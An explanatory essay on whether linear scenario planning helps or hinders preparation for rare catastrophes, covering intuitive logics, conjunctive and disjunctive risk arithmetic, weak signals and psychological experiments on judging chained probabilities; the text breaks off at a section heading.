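# Does step-by-step scenario planning help or hinder preparation for unlikely catastrophes?

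## What scenario planning is and what the dispute is about

Scenario planning means writing several accounts of how the future might unfold and then testing plans against each one. Companies use it to weigh investments, governments to check policies, and armed forces to think through possible wars. Each account is usually a story of cause and effect, in which one event leads to another until the world is quite different from how it began.

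The dispute is about whether step-by-step scenarios help people prepare for very unlikely catastrophes that would do enormous damage, often called tail risks. Critics say that a disaster can happen in many ways and that a scenario fixes attention on one of them. Defenders reply that a plan can look sound for years, and that people find its flaws only when somebody writes down, step by step, what would happen.

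Experience does little to settle the dispute. In *Scenarios*, an article on his years as a planner at the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack (1985) compared accidents in the oil trade to typhoons in the Philippines, which are frequent enough that Filipinos build their roofs carefully, knowing the test will come but not when. A plan for a once-in-a-century catastrophe is tested once, if at all, and by then it is too late to change the plan. Incentives also discourage preparation. Wright and Goodwin point out in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that nobody earns credit for a disaster that did not happen, while the cost of preventing it is immediately obvious. They doubt that airlines would have paid to armour cockpit doors before September 2001. A faulty planning method can therefore go unnoticed for decades.

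### From RAND to Shell

Most histories of scenario planning begin with Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, date the first uses to the 1950s and name the French government alongside RAND and the US military. MacKay and McKiernan (2018), in *Scenario Thinking*, add early British work on public policy that many accounts overlook. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, treated a scenario as an account of "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation, such as the outbreak of a war. People at RAND were already concerned that these early scenarios were too narrow. DeWeerd (1973), in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, complained that defence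 analysts usually wrote them for a single crisis that the client had picked in advance.

Shell took the idea into business. Wack, then at the company's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and applied it to two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would loosen or keep its control of the oil market. Two answers to each question gave four scenarios. He was disappointed, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only simplistic and conflicting strategies, though studying the uncertainties closely did teach his team which parts of the future were already settled. He and his colleague Edward Newland later developed a fuller system, which Shell recommended to the whole group in 1973. Consultants later made the four-scenario version their default. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) reports that this version became so dominant that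 most practitioners did not know it was one of more than two dozen techniques.

### The eight stages of intuitive logics

The four-box version belongs to a method called intuitive logics. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, divide the method into eight stages and illustrate them with further waves of coronavirus in the United Kingdom. In an imaginary case on the same topic, a hospital director and a dozen colleagues want to know whether their intensive-care unit could cope with another wave.

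1. The group agrees on a focal issue, the question that the whole exercise serves. Here it is the pressure that new waves will put on the unit over the next five years.
2. It lists driving forces, meaning anything that could affect the focal issue: new variants, fading immunity, vaccine uptake, nurses' pay, training places, the price of supplies.
3. It sorts the forces into clusters and draws arrows from causes to effects. Every cluster ends in one "resolved outcome". Variants, immunity and vaccine uptake lead to the number of seriously ill patients; pay and training places lead to the share of nursing posts that stand empty. The diagrams are neutral at this point. An arrow shows that vaccine uptake affects illness, and leaves open whether illness will rise or fall.
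4. For each cluster the group writes two versions, which end in the two most extreme outcomes that its members still find plausible. They settle on 200 and 2,000 seriously ill patients a winter, and on 5 and 30 per cent of nursing posts empty.
5. It ranks the clusters by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much they matter to the focal issue, and keeps the top two. The cluster on the price of supplies drops out.
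6. It crosses the two survivors to make a two-by-two matrix.
7. It adds descriptors, short notes on what life is like in each quadrant.
8. It turns the notes into four stories, each of which explains how its pair of outcomes came about.

| | 5% of nursing posts empty | 30% of nursing posts empty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 seriously ill patients | Quiet winters, spare capacity | A shortage of nurses that few people notice |
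| 2,000 seriously ill patients | Full wards, enough staff | Beds without nurses, ambulances turned away |

The story for the bottom right-hand box might begin with a pay dispute in spring that drives nurses abroad. In October a variant appears that evades the vaccine, and admissions climb through November. The hospital cancels surgery to free beds but doesn't have enough nurses to staff them, and by Christmas it is turning ambulances away.

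Once the stories are written, the group takes up its plans, which it has kept apart until now, and tests each one against all four stories. GO-Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), a template from the UK Government Office for Science, is a grid with policy options down the side and scenarios along the top. Officials mark each cell "robust", "modify" or "will not work". Buying more ventilators would suit the hospital with full wards and enough staff. It would waste money in the two quiet boxes and fail in the last, where the wards are full and nobody is free to run the machines. Training surgical nurses in intensive care would help in both of the crowded boxes and cost little in the others. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) has a shorter, five-step version, for which it recommends at least eight to twelve people and a workshop of four to five hours.

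### What makes a scenario linear

The hospital story is linear in that it is a single chain of events, each causing the next. "Linear scenario planning" describes planning with such stories, though no school of planners goes by that name. The form is common. In a review of the field, Hughes notes that most attempts to classify scenarios treat a scenario as a succession of events through time.

Sometimes events do follow a predictable sequence. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which high water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Wright and Goodwin counter with a view from the essayist Nassim Taleb, who denies that history runs like a row of falling dominoes. On this view, an event usually has many causes and many effects, and the chain that mattered becomes clear only afterwards.

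The method has planners write four stories, so the charge of linearity applies differently to a single story and to the set. A single story follows one pathway from the present to a catastrophe and leaves out the others. The four stories together cover more pathways, but they all start from the same present and the same list of driving forces, and the same two clusters shape them all. Wright and Goodwin observe that a group which had picked other clusters might have written quite different stories. They grant that planners also work lesser uncertainties into the plots, but the two clusters chosen in the ranking still define the set. A cyberattack on patient records would close the intensive-care unit as surely as a shortage of nurses, yet it appears in none of the four stories. Somebody may have raised it at stage 2 and the group ranked it too low, or nobody may have thought of it. In the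 latter case it is an unanticipated cause, and the later stages will not add it, however carefully the group carries them out.

The method also excludes some events by design. One of the two authors ran exercises for staff of a large British defence company, who sometimes proposed a meteor strike or an alien invasion. Under the rules, a meteor strike cannot enter a story, however damaging it would be, because no chain of causes leads to it from present-day affairs.

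### Probability, plausibility and surprise

The choice of the word "plausible" in stage 4 is important. Probability is a number for how likely something is, and assigning probabilities across the possible outcomes requires listing them first. Plausibility is a looser idea that means how well a story fits what people already know. Scenario planners prefer it because a rare event has too thin a record to support a trustworthy number, and because a very small number can lead people to stop thinking about the event. Some theorists have tried to justify this preference formally. *Improving scenario methodology* (Wright, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) describes work that derives intuitive logics from the axioms of George Shackle's theory of potential surprise, as a rival to decision analysis based on probabilities.

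Surprise is the clash between what happens and what people expected. Suppose the worst winter the director remembers brought 900 seriously ill patients. She might call 1,000 probable, and she would call 2,000 plausible because she can explain how a new variant would cause it. A winter with 10,000 would surprise her, and she would most likely remove that figure at stage 4.

Derbyshire and colleagues argue that replacing probability with plausibility may stretch planners' thinking less than advocates suppose, because people judge both in much the same way, by past experience and present knowledge. They also think that adding a catch-all "other" category to the list does not help much, since a planner who admits that unknown outcomes exist can still be surprised by them. Kahn recognized part of this problem in 1967, when he called plausibility a great virtue in a scenario but warned planners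 not to confine themselves to it, because "we should expect to go on being surprised".

### Three uses that the debate confuses

People write scenarios to predict what will happen, to widen the range of possibilities they and others consider, or to stress-test a plan. A scenario can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, and much of the dispute comes from judging scenarios written for one purpose by the standards of another.

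A scenario used as a prediction succeeds if the events it describes happen. Nearly every authority on the method rejects this use. Kahn did, GO-Science does, and Harvard Business Review (2013) wrote that Shell's approach "has never really been about predicting the future". Yet the method owes much of its fame to the belief that Shell's planners foresaw the 1973 oil crisis. Some authors do intend their stories as forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a research group, describes AI 2027, its story about the arrival of very powerful AI, as a forecast.

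Widening is judged differently, by whether participants end up taking seriously something they would otherwise have ignored. This was Wack's main aim at Shell. He came to think that a well-made document was worth little unless it changed how managers pictured the world, and he included a "surprise-free" scenario so that they would recognise their own outlook before considering the other scenarios.

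A stress test succeeds if it finds a weakness in the plan, even if its story is unlikely and never comes true. The hospital learns that ventilators are useless without nurses whether or not the terrible winter arrives. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows this logic. Its five stories leave out any action by the British government so that officials can insert a policy and see what it changes. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* treats such testing as separate from scenario planning, which it regards as a way to explore possibilities and prepare for different contingencies. The distinction is useful, although the same workshop often does both.

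### Where the parties stand

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, argues that detailed stories mislead people about tail risks. A risk is conjunctive if several things must all happen before the harm comes, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. He argues that human extinction is disjunctive, because any of a long list of causes would do, including some that nobody has foreseen. A detailed scenario is a conjunction, so every added detail makes it less probable, though often more convincing. Psychologists use the term "simulation heuristic" for the tendency to judge an event more likely because it is easy to imagine. Yudkowsky worries that people then spend money on the threats they can picture vividly. He suggests they might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than for a defence against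 nanotechnological attack from anywhere, though the more general defence is worth more.

Others think the problem is relying on a single scenario. Chermack and colleagues, who defend scenario planning, argue that a few contrasting scenarios help offset narrow thinking and overconfidence. Wright and Goodwin, who are more critical, accept that considering several different causal chains may be one way to keep planners from trusting any one of them too much. British officials, however, prepare for emergencies using a reasonable worst-case scenario, a single severe but plausible version of each risk. How much several scenarios help depends on whether they differ in the ways that turn out to matter.

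The AI Futures Project goes further and treats concrete stories as a minimum standard for any ambitious plan. A blueprint does not guarantee a builder the contract, but a client would be foolish to hire him without one. Similarly, if a policy's advocates cannot write a plausible story in which it solves the hard problems, something is wrong with the policy. The group concedes that a scenario picks one path through the future and that its writers may come to believe in that path too firmly. Its position is closer to Yudkowsky's than it looks, because he objects to the effect of vivid stories on estimates and budgets, while the group values their effect on draft plans. Both can be right, but they conflict once somebody has to decide how much to spend on the danger in the story and how much on all the others.

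A last group wants to supplement or replace linear scenarios. Wright and Goodwin would add backward logic, in which planners start from an extreme outcome and ask what could have caused it, and a separate list of shocks that no causal story leads to. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) recommends extreme scenarios focused on recovery, on the grounds that the causes of the next great shock will be hard to predict and probably impossible to avoid. Those who would replace scenarios rely instead on resilience, the ability to maintain or restore essential functions whatever caused the disruption. In practice this means all-hazards planning, which builds capacities useful in many kinds of emergency instead of a separate plan for each. The obvious difficulty is cost. Wright and Goodwin consider it impossible to prepare for every scenario, and they found that crisis management researchers,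 who urge organisations to prepare for a wide range of crises, had not worked out how much of that preparation is worth paying for.

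## The theoretical case: one chain of events and many routes to disaster

Much of the case against linear scenarios rests on two theoretical arguments. The first is that any single chain of events is unlikely, and a planner who blocks it leaves every other route to disaster open. The second is that planners who build scenarios from causal links will leave out events whose causes they cannot yet see. The strength of each argument depends mainly on what the routes to a given disaster have in common.

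### One chain and twenty routes

A story might have six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous step has happened. Each step is likely, but the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. A seventh, equally likely step lowers it to 21 per cent. The examples in this section, including this one, are invented to show how probabilities combine and do not estimate any real danger.

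Wright and Goodwin conclude that each detailed scenario has an "infinitesimal" likelihood of occurring because it settles many uncertainties at once. They are right, but the same is true of any sufficiently detailed account of the future, including one that turns out to be accurate. This is a strong objection to using a scenario as a prediction, but hardly an objection to using it as a stress test.

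A disjunctive risk, by contrast, grows with each additional route to disaster. Suppose twenty independent routes lead to the same catastrophe, and each has a 2 per cent chance of happening in the next fifty years. None looks alarming alone, but the chance of escaping all twenty is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so the chance of at least one happening is about 33 per cent.

A planner has money for one measure. If she studies a single route in detail and blocks it completely, the risk falls from 33 to 32 per cent. If she buys something general, such as a reserve of trained staff, and it makes every route a tenth less likely to end in catastrophe, the risk falls to 30.5 per cent. If it halved the likelihood for every route, the risk would fall to 18 per cent. A general measure would match a perfect defence against one route if it made each of the twenty routes only about a twentieth less likely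 to end in catastrophe.

The specific defence can even leave her worse off, which is the core of Yudkowsky's worry about vivid threats and budgets. Suppose it draws money and attention away from the other nineteen routes, and the chance of each rises from 2 to 2.2 per cent. The total chance of disaster is then 34.5 per cent, higher than before she started.

### When one route carries most of the risk

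The conclusion reverses when most of the danger comes from one route. If one route has a 30 per cent chance and the other nineteen have 0.2 per cent each, the total is again about 33 per cent. Blocking the most likely route now leaves less than 4 per cent, while halving the chance of all twenty leaves about 17 per cent.

| | Twenty routes at 2% | One route at 30%, nineteen at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
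| No measure | 33% | 33% |
| Block one route (the largest, if they differ) | 32% | under 4% |
| Cut every route by a tenth | 30.5% | 29.5% |
| Halve every route | 18% | 17% |

When the probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum, so blocking one route removes about that route's share of the total. A general measure that cuts every route's probability by some fraction cuts the total by about the same fraction. The specific defence therefore reduces the total more if the route's share is larger than that fraction. The share is 5 per cent in the table's first case and about 89 per cent in the second. Cost also matters, since a defence that removes a twentieth of the risk for a hundredth of the money is good value.

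Shell in the early 1970s may have faced a risk concentrated in one chain of events. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, credits one of the company's scenarios, the "producer miscalculation case", with helping it decide to cut production capacity when the oil crises came, while rivals kept capacity that no longer suited the market. If he is right, one scenario covered much of the risk. But he chose the case knowing how it ended. A planner has to know beforehand which route carries most of the risk, and with rare events that is often uncertain.

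It is also unclear what should count as one route. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the nuclear risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) point out that an entry such as "pipe break" is a category covering breaks of many kinds and sizes. The same plant's risk therefore looks scattered if an analyst lists each size separately and concentrated if the analyst lists them as a single entry. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, add that different ways of listing scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. For a planner, it makes sense to treat everything a single measure would stop as one route. If one valve contains breaks of every size, for example, they are all one route for a planner deciding whether to buy that valve.

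### Steps and routes that depend on each other

The 80 per cent in the first example was the chance of each step given the one before. Planners can easily forget this and multiply the chances of each step considered alone. Suppose that each of six steps has a 20 per cent chance when considered alone, but that each step after the first has an 80 per cent chance once the one before it has happened. Multiplying the separate figures gives 0.2⁶, or one in 15,625. The correct answer is 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or 6.6 per cent, which is about a thousand times higher.

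The hospital in the imaginary case could make this mistake. A variant that fills the wards also infects the staff, but a manager who multiplied the small probabilities of full wards and mass sickness among nurses would dismiss the combination. The conjunctive argument is a good reason to doubt that a particular story will come true, but careless multiplication can persuade people that a serious danger is negligible because "too many things would have to go wrong".

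Dependence between steps can also make the later steps of a chain less likely, because people notice the early ones and react. Wright and Goodwin give the example of a forecast that a party will win an election, which may change how people vote and so cause the party to lose. A scenario that leaves out such reactions overstates the danger.

Routes also depend on each other. If twenty routes have a 2 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one happens is 2 per cent if they always happen together and 40 per cent if no two can happen together. If they are independent, it is 33 per cent, as in the first example. For a case in between, suppose a country has a one in ten chance of entering a long period of weak government, during which each route has an 11 per cent chance, and that otherwise each has a 1 per cent chance. Each route still averages 2 per cent. Because the catastrophes now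 tend to happen together, the chance of at least one drops to 25 per cent, while the chance of two or more rises from 6 to 8 per cent. Blocking one route lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by less than a percentage point, while preventing the period of weak government lowers it to 18 per cent.

Because the routes to disaster are correlated, a simple count of them is misleading, and a condition that many routes share is a far better target for preparation than any single route. Correlation does little to justify a scenario that follows one route and leaves out that condition.

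An intelligent opponent also makes the routes depend on one another. Derbyshire traces scenario planning partly to the choice of new weapons in the Cold War, when a weapon's value depended on what the Soviet Union would build in response. A defence that blocks one route may send an attacker to another, making that one more likely. A planner who blocked one route would then gain less than the one percentage point in the table, and possibly nothing.

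Few dangers are purely conjunctive or purely disjunctive. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on a discussion site about how to do the most good, calls both models simplifications and describes a mixed form in which disaster follows if A and B both happen or if C happens. At the hospital, A could be a terrible winter (20 per cent), B a shortage of nurses (25 per cent) and C a cyberattack that closes the unit (5 per cent). If the three are independent, A and B coincide 5 per cent of the time and the total risk is just under 10 per cent. Ending the nurse shortage would cut the total to 5 per cent, and so would stopping every cyberattack. The hospital can't control the winter, but ending the shortage is enough to block that route to disaster, because a conjunction fails if any one of its parts is missing. Writing out the steps is a good way to find the part that planners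 can change.

Some disasters fit none of these forms well. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Wright and Goodwin cite, studied technologies whose parts interact in complicated ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble in one spreads quickly to others. He thought that failures in such systems would inevitably combine in ways nobody expected. Wright and Goodwin also borrow an example from Taleb, in which the paths of two planets are predictable indefinitely, but once a small comet enters the system, tiny differences in its position can eventually have enormous effects. In systems like these, an analyst may be able to name events A, B and C only after the accident.

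### Events with no visible cause

The argument about causes starts from the rule that every event in a scenario must have a cause in the present, which kept the meteor strike out of the defence company's workshop. Wright and Goodwin name other surprises whose causes may not be apparent in advance, including natural disasters, malicious rumours and accidents that cause serious pollution. They also suspect that people who have spent two days on four detailed futures may come to discount whatever those futures leave out.

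The events that groups do include in their scenarios also tend to be similar. Wright and Goodwin cite a study by Frances O'Brien, a teacher of scenario planning, who found that participants repeatedly emphasised economic factors such as exchange rates and interest rates, and whatever the media were worried about at the time, a tendency she called "future myopia". The method also gives a group no way to judge whether its numerical ranges are wide enough, for example when its scenarios run from an economy that shrinks by 1 per cent to one that grows by 4 per cent.

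Derbyshire and Wright (2014) argue in *Preparing for the future* that the emphasis on how events cause one another limits how well intuitive logics can prepare anyone. They propose an alternative that treats uncertainty as a product of indeterminism, the idea that the present does not fix the future. If they are right, even a planner who knew everything about the present could not work out the correct chain of events.

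A weaker claim would be enough for the argument, and the meteor is an odd example. A meteor strike has an ordinary cause, the meteor's orbit. It lacks only a connection to anything that staff at a defence company would put on their list. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside wasn't risky at all, while people who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. "No visible cause" likewise describes what the planners know. An astronomer in the group could have supplied the missing connection, and practitioners invite outsiders with unusual views for this reason.

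Outsiders cannot help with causes that nobody knows. Wright and Goodwin illustrate this with another of Taleb's examples, a forecaster at a medieval university who would have had to think of electricity, the atomic bomb and the internet. To predict an invention in any detail, he would need much of the knowledge required to make it, and people could then start making it. This problem affects every method that depends on listing dangers, including the brainstormed list of shocks that Wright and Goodwin recommend as a supplement. Linear scenarios are at a particular disadvantage only when somebody already knows of a danger and the method's rules exclude it.

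In those cases planners could relax the rule. A group can write "a cyberattack has destroyed the patient records" at the top of the page, without explaining who did it, and work out step by step what happens on the wards over the next week. The story is still a chain of causes and effects, but it begins with the shock instead of ending with it. Wright and Goodwin prefer to keep such events on a separate list because they think unexplained shocks would make the stories less coherent. Coherence matters if the purpose is to understand how the future might develop, but it matters much less in a stress test, where the hospital needs to know whether it could cope.

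The critics still want planners to think about causes. Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, complain that in practice the method concentrates on whatever sets a change in motion, which Aristotle called the efficient cause. His other causes were what a thing is made of, how it is arranged and what it is for. The efficient cause of the hospital's crisis is a new variant, but causes of the other kinds include a building with no spare rooms and a rota with no slack. The variant is part of only one route to disaster, while the building and the rota would make many other emergencies worse.

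### Why early warnings look better in stories than in life

If disasters follow chains of events, the early links should serve as warnings. Planners call these hints weak signals. In *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire describe a weak signal as an ambiguous, apparently unimportant trend that could still have a large effect, and that becomes an early warning only once somebody interprets it correctly. Derbyshire and Wright argue that the emphasis on causes in intuitive logics gives a misleading impression of how useful these signals are.

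A made-up example suggests how the impression could arise. Suppose a certain war has a 1 per cent chance of breaking out in any year. Border unrest precedes the war in 80 per cent of cases, but it also occurs in 10 per cent of the years in which no war follows. When unrest begins, the chance of war is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7.5 per cent, so there are roughly twelve false alarms for every true one. Somebody who writes a scenario about the war will put the unrest in an early paragraph, where it will look like an obvious warning. Nobody writes scenarios about the years in which the unrest came to nothing. Readers of the scenario therefore learn that unrest usually precedes the war, but not how rarely war follows unrest, which is what somebody watching the border needs to know.

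The signal is still of some use, because it raises the estimated chance of war more than sevenfold. That may justify a limited response, such as checking stocks and cancelling leave, but it could not justify mobilising every time the signal appears.

Real observers are worse off than this, because they don't know which of thousands of trends to watch. Rowe and colleagues note that more information brings more noise and uses up attention, and that people readily see patterns where there are none. They also report the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's complaint that scenarios encourage managers to wait for the events they have already imagined, which may leave them slow to recognise anything else. They add that some futures leave no trace in the present, and they regard these as the most profound source of uncertainty.

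The Strategist takes nearly the opposite view. It accepts that trends always come with early warnings, but sees this as no objection to extreme scenarios, because their purpose is to test decisions. It holds that the hard part is having the conviction to act. Some evidence supports this last point. Wright and Goodwin cite two business scholars, Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who called the attacks of September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron "predictable surprises" because the people in charge had the information they needed and did not act on it. Yet Wright and Goodwin also observe that journalists wrote little about the likelihood of terrorism inside the United States before the attacks, and analysed the causes in detail only afterwards. Both observations can be true of the same attack, because people can have the information they need without it standing out from everything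 else they have.

Some of the critics have since found a use for scenarios in this search. Rowe and colleagues, who include Wright and Derbyshire, propose writing a deliberately wide range of good and bad scenarios, then asking what evidence would already exist if each one were developing, so that scanners know what to look for. This is a sensible way to narrow the search, and it is more consistent with the earlier criticism than it first appears. It may help with dangers that somebody has imagined and that leave traces. It does not help with other dangers or reduce the number of false alarms from any one signal.

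### A number for what nobody has listed

Risk analysts faced the problem of missing scenarios in the 1970s, when the US government published its Reactor Safety Study, an attempt to calculate the danger from nuclear power stations. Kaplan and Garrick define a risk by asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table that lists each scenario with its probability and damage. Critics of the reactor study said they would never trust the result, however careful the work, because no finite list could cover the infinite number of possible scenarios. They worried about the scenarios that the analysts had not thought of.

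Kaplan and Garrick concede that any list of a reactor's risks will be incomplete, but they argue that this alone cannot decide whether to build one, because the alternatives also carry risks that cannot be fully listed. This argument is only partly convincing. The gaps cancel out only if they are about equally large for every option, and there is no reason why they should be. People have used coal for centuries, while a new technology may carry many more unforeseen risks.

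Their other answer is to add a last row to the table of scenarios, called "other", which stands for everything nobody has thought of. Analysts can then estimate a number for that row with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The new belief in any candidate figure is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence if that figure were true. The evidence, in their account, is that no "other" scenario has happened yet.

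The method works well for frequent surprises and poorly for rare ones. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unlisted disasters strike once in 20 years or once in 1,000, and then learns that none has struck in 50 years. The probability she assigns to the higher rate drops from 50 per cent to about 8. If the two possible rates are instead once in 1,000 years and once in 10,000, the same record lowers that probability only from 50 per cent to 49. An engineer can improve on this by pooling the records of many similar plants. For a catastrophe that would affect the whole world there is only one record, so the estimate for tail risks stays close to the analyst's initial guess.

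Kaplan and Garrick explain that the count for the "other" row is always zero, because analysts give an unlisted scenario its own row once it has happened. The zero is therefore true by definition and is no evidence that surprises are rare. If five accidents in fifty years had each come from outside the list in use at the time, the current "other" count would still be zero. The rate at which analysts have had to add rows would be a better guide, and five additions in fifty years would suggest roughly one surprise a decade.

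Some theorists reject assigning probabilities to such events altogether. Derbyshire relies on Shackle's distinction between repeatable choices and a "crucial decision", which changes the circumstances in which it was made so that nobody can face the same choice again. Past frequencies are therefore no guide to its outcome. Kaplan and Garrick in effect reply that a probability measures confidence and needs no repetition. In their example, a basket holds a thousand numbered coupons, and anyone who is as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives the event a probability of 0.632. They think probability is needed precisely when data are lacking. This dispute matters less to planning than it seems to, because a planner who refuses to attach numbers can still ask whether one route carries most of the danger and whether several routes share a step.

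The philosopher Toby Ord did fill in an "other" row for the whole of humanity. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He gives artificial intelligence that does not share human aims a one in ten chance of causing one, and he gives engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks from human activity the same chance, one in 30. He asks readers not to treat the figures as precise or completely objective, because he means them only to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, warns that people may still anchor too strongly on them.

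Ord's table gives some support to both sides. Unforeseen risks, which no scenario written today can describe, make up about a fifth of his total. But AI alone makes up more than half, which looks more like the concentrated example than the twenty equal routes. AI is itself a category, however, and people disagree about whether the dangers within it have enough in common for one defence to stop them.

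An "other" row also gives a planner very little to act on. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that people assessing risks should move as many possibilities as they can from that row to the list, where they can think about them. Scenarios are one way to do this. Planners can still use a number in the "other" row to decide roughly how much of the budget should go to measures that work whatever happens.

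### One story for many routes

The best reply to both arguments is that even a very improbable scenario can be useful if it exposes a weakness common to many routes to disaster. It then matters little that the scenario covers only one of those routes.

A last variation on the twenty routes shows how strong the reply is. Suppose there are twenty possible triggers, each with a 4 per cent chance of occurring, and that any of them leads to catastrophe only if the emergency communications network also fails, which has a 50 per cent chance. Each route still has a 2 per cent chance, as before, but the total chance of catastrophe is 28 per cent rather than the original 33, because all the routes now depend on the same network. A planner picks one trigger roughly at random and writes a story about it. The story has a 2 per cent chance of coming true, and if she uses it only to prevent that trigger,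 the total falls from 28 to 27 per cent. But if she discovers a fault in the network while working out who would telephone whom, and engineers then halve the chance that the network fails, the total falls to 14 per cent. She would have found the same fault by starting from most of the other triggers.

The reply also partly answers the argument about causes. If a flood scenario leads planners to repair a communications network, the network will also help after a meteor strike or an event in Ord's unforeseen category, as long as the survivors need to communicate, even if the planners never thought of that event.

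Removing a shared fault can help even if only some routes depend on it. If three of the original twenty routes share a fault and the routes are otherwise independent, removing it lowers the overall risk from 33 per cent to roughly 29. That gain is modest, but larger than the gain from cutting the probability of every route by a tenth.

How often real disasters share a weakness is an empirical question. In *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*, Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) give the example of speculative bubbles, from the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s through the British railway mania of the 1840s to the mortgage crisis of 2008. The assets had almost nothing in common, but in their view the central cause each time was that people expected prices to keep rising and took excessive risks. A bank that tested itself in 1995 against a story about railway shares might therefore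 have learned something about mortgages. Bradfield and his colleagues also warn that historians select a few causes from an endless supply, so a recurring cause may partly reflect what the historian was looking for. Perrow's accidents are evidence against a shared weakness, because failures that combine in unexpected ways need not involve any one weak point.

Even where a shared weakness exists, people may read a story and fix the wrong thing. The hospital's story about a variant and a pay dispute could lead the director to train more staff for intensive care, which would help in almost any emergency. It could just as reasonably lead her to stockpile a vaccine for one virus. The story may also miss the weakness, as all four hospital scenarios miss the patient records. Having four stories with the same blind spot protects the hospital no better than having one, but may make people more confident.

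Before spending money on a repair that a story suggests, a planner can ask how many other disasters it would help with, including some unrelated to the story. Engineers have a tool for this called a fault tree, which starts from a failure and branches backwards into everything that could cause it. A weakness that appears on many branches is shared by many routes to the failure. In a story told from beginning to end, the same weakness appears only once, and nothing distinguishes it from details that matter only to that plot.

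### What would have to be true

Building a defence against the specific events in a scenario is worth the money if one route to disaster accounts for much of the risk and planners can tell which one. Planners can also use a scenario to search for weaknesses, but this works only if many routes pass through the same few points and working through one route in detail reveals them. A hospital plausibly meets these conditions, since epidemics, train crashes and heatwaves all create demand for beds and nurses.

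The critics are right about dangers that can arise in many ways that have little in common. They are also right about cases where planners prepare only for the specific scenario they imagined, using money that had funded more general protection. The same is true if most of the risk comes from causes that nobody has listed and that do harm in ways unlike any familiar scenario. Human extinction may be such a case. An asteroid, an engineered virus and a hostile machine have few steps in common before the harm begins, although food stores and scattered populations might help people survive more than one of them.

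But the critics' arithmetic also depends on an assumption. In the first example, a single general measure halved all twenty routes. It could do that only by acting on something the routes had in common, either a condition that comes before them all or the recovery that follows. If the routes shared nothing, broad resilience would require twenty separate measures. The case for broad resilience and the defence of scenarios as stress tests therefore both assume that the routes share a weakness. Where they do, both sides should want to spend the money on it, and they disagree about whether people are more likely to find it by working through a story or by looking for it directly.

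## What laboratory experiments show about reading and building scenarios

Whether people find weaknesses better through a story or a direct search depends on how they think, and psychologists have been testing parts of that question since the 1970s. Most of their experiments study judgement by measuring how likely an event seems after people read a story about it, what they overlook in a list of dangers, or how wide a range of outcomes they consider. Only a few involve anything like a scenario exercise.

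### Chains seem too likely and lists too safe

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel which suggests that planners do not get the arithmetic of chains and routes even roughly right in their heads. People chose between pairs of bets on coloured marbles. The simple bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50 per cent red. The chain bet was on drawing red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag that was 90 per cent red. The "at least once" bet was on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red.

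Most people preferred the chain to the simple bet, and the simple bet to the "at least once" bet. In both cases they chose the bet that was less likely to win. The chain succeeds 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷), the simple bet 50 per cent and the "at least once" bet 52 per cent (1 − 0.9⁷).

Tversky and Kahneman put the mistake down to anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it too little. In another demonstration, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 typically guessed that African countries made up 25 per cent of the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 typically guessed 45 per cent. In the marble bets, people start from the 90 or the 10 per cent, and their estimates for all seven draws stay too close to it.

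A plan usually works only if every step does, so people tend to overestimate its chance of success. A nuclear reactor or a human body breaks down if any one essential part fails, so people tend to underestimate that risk. Critics of linear scenarios would expect both errors. A reader who anchors on the 80 per cent chance of each step in a six-step story will probably judge the whole story much more likely than its true 26 per cent. If she anchors on the 2 per cent chance of each of twenty routes to disaster, she will put the chance of at least one occurring well below the true 33 per cent.

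The marble bets show the direction of the error better than its size, because choosing the chain over the simple bet lowers the chance of winning by only two percentage points. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, found larger errors when he asked people for the numerical probability of events that required three independent things to happen. Fewer than half consistently rated the combination no more likely than its least likely part, and as a group they greatly overestimated its probability. He asked the question in several ways, and many people made mistakes each time.

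### Why a detailed story seems likelier

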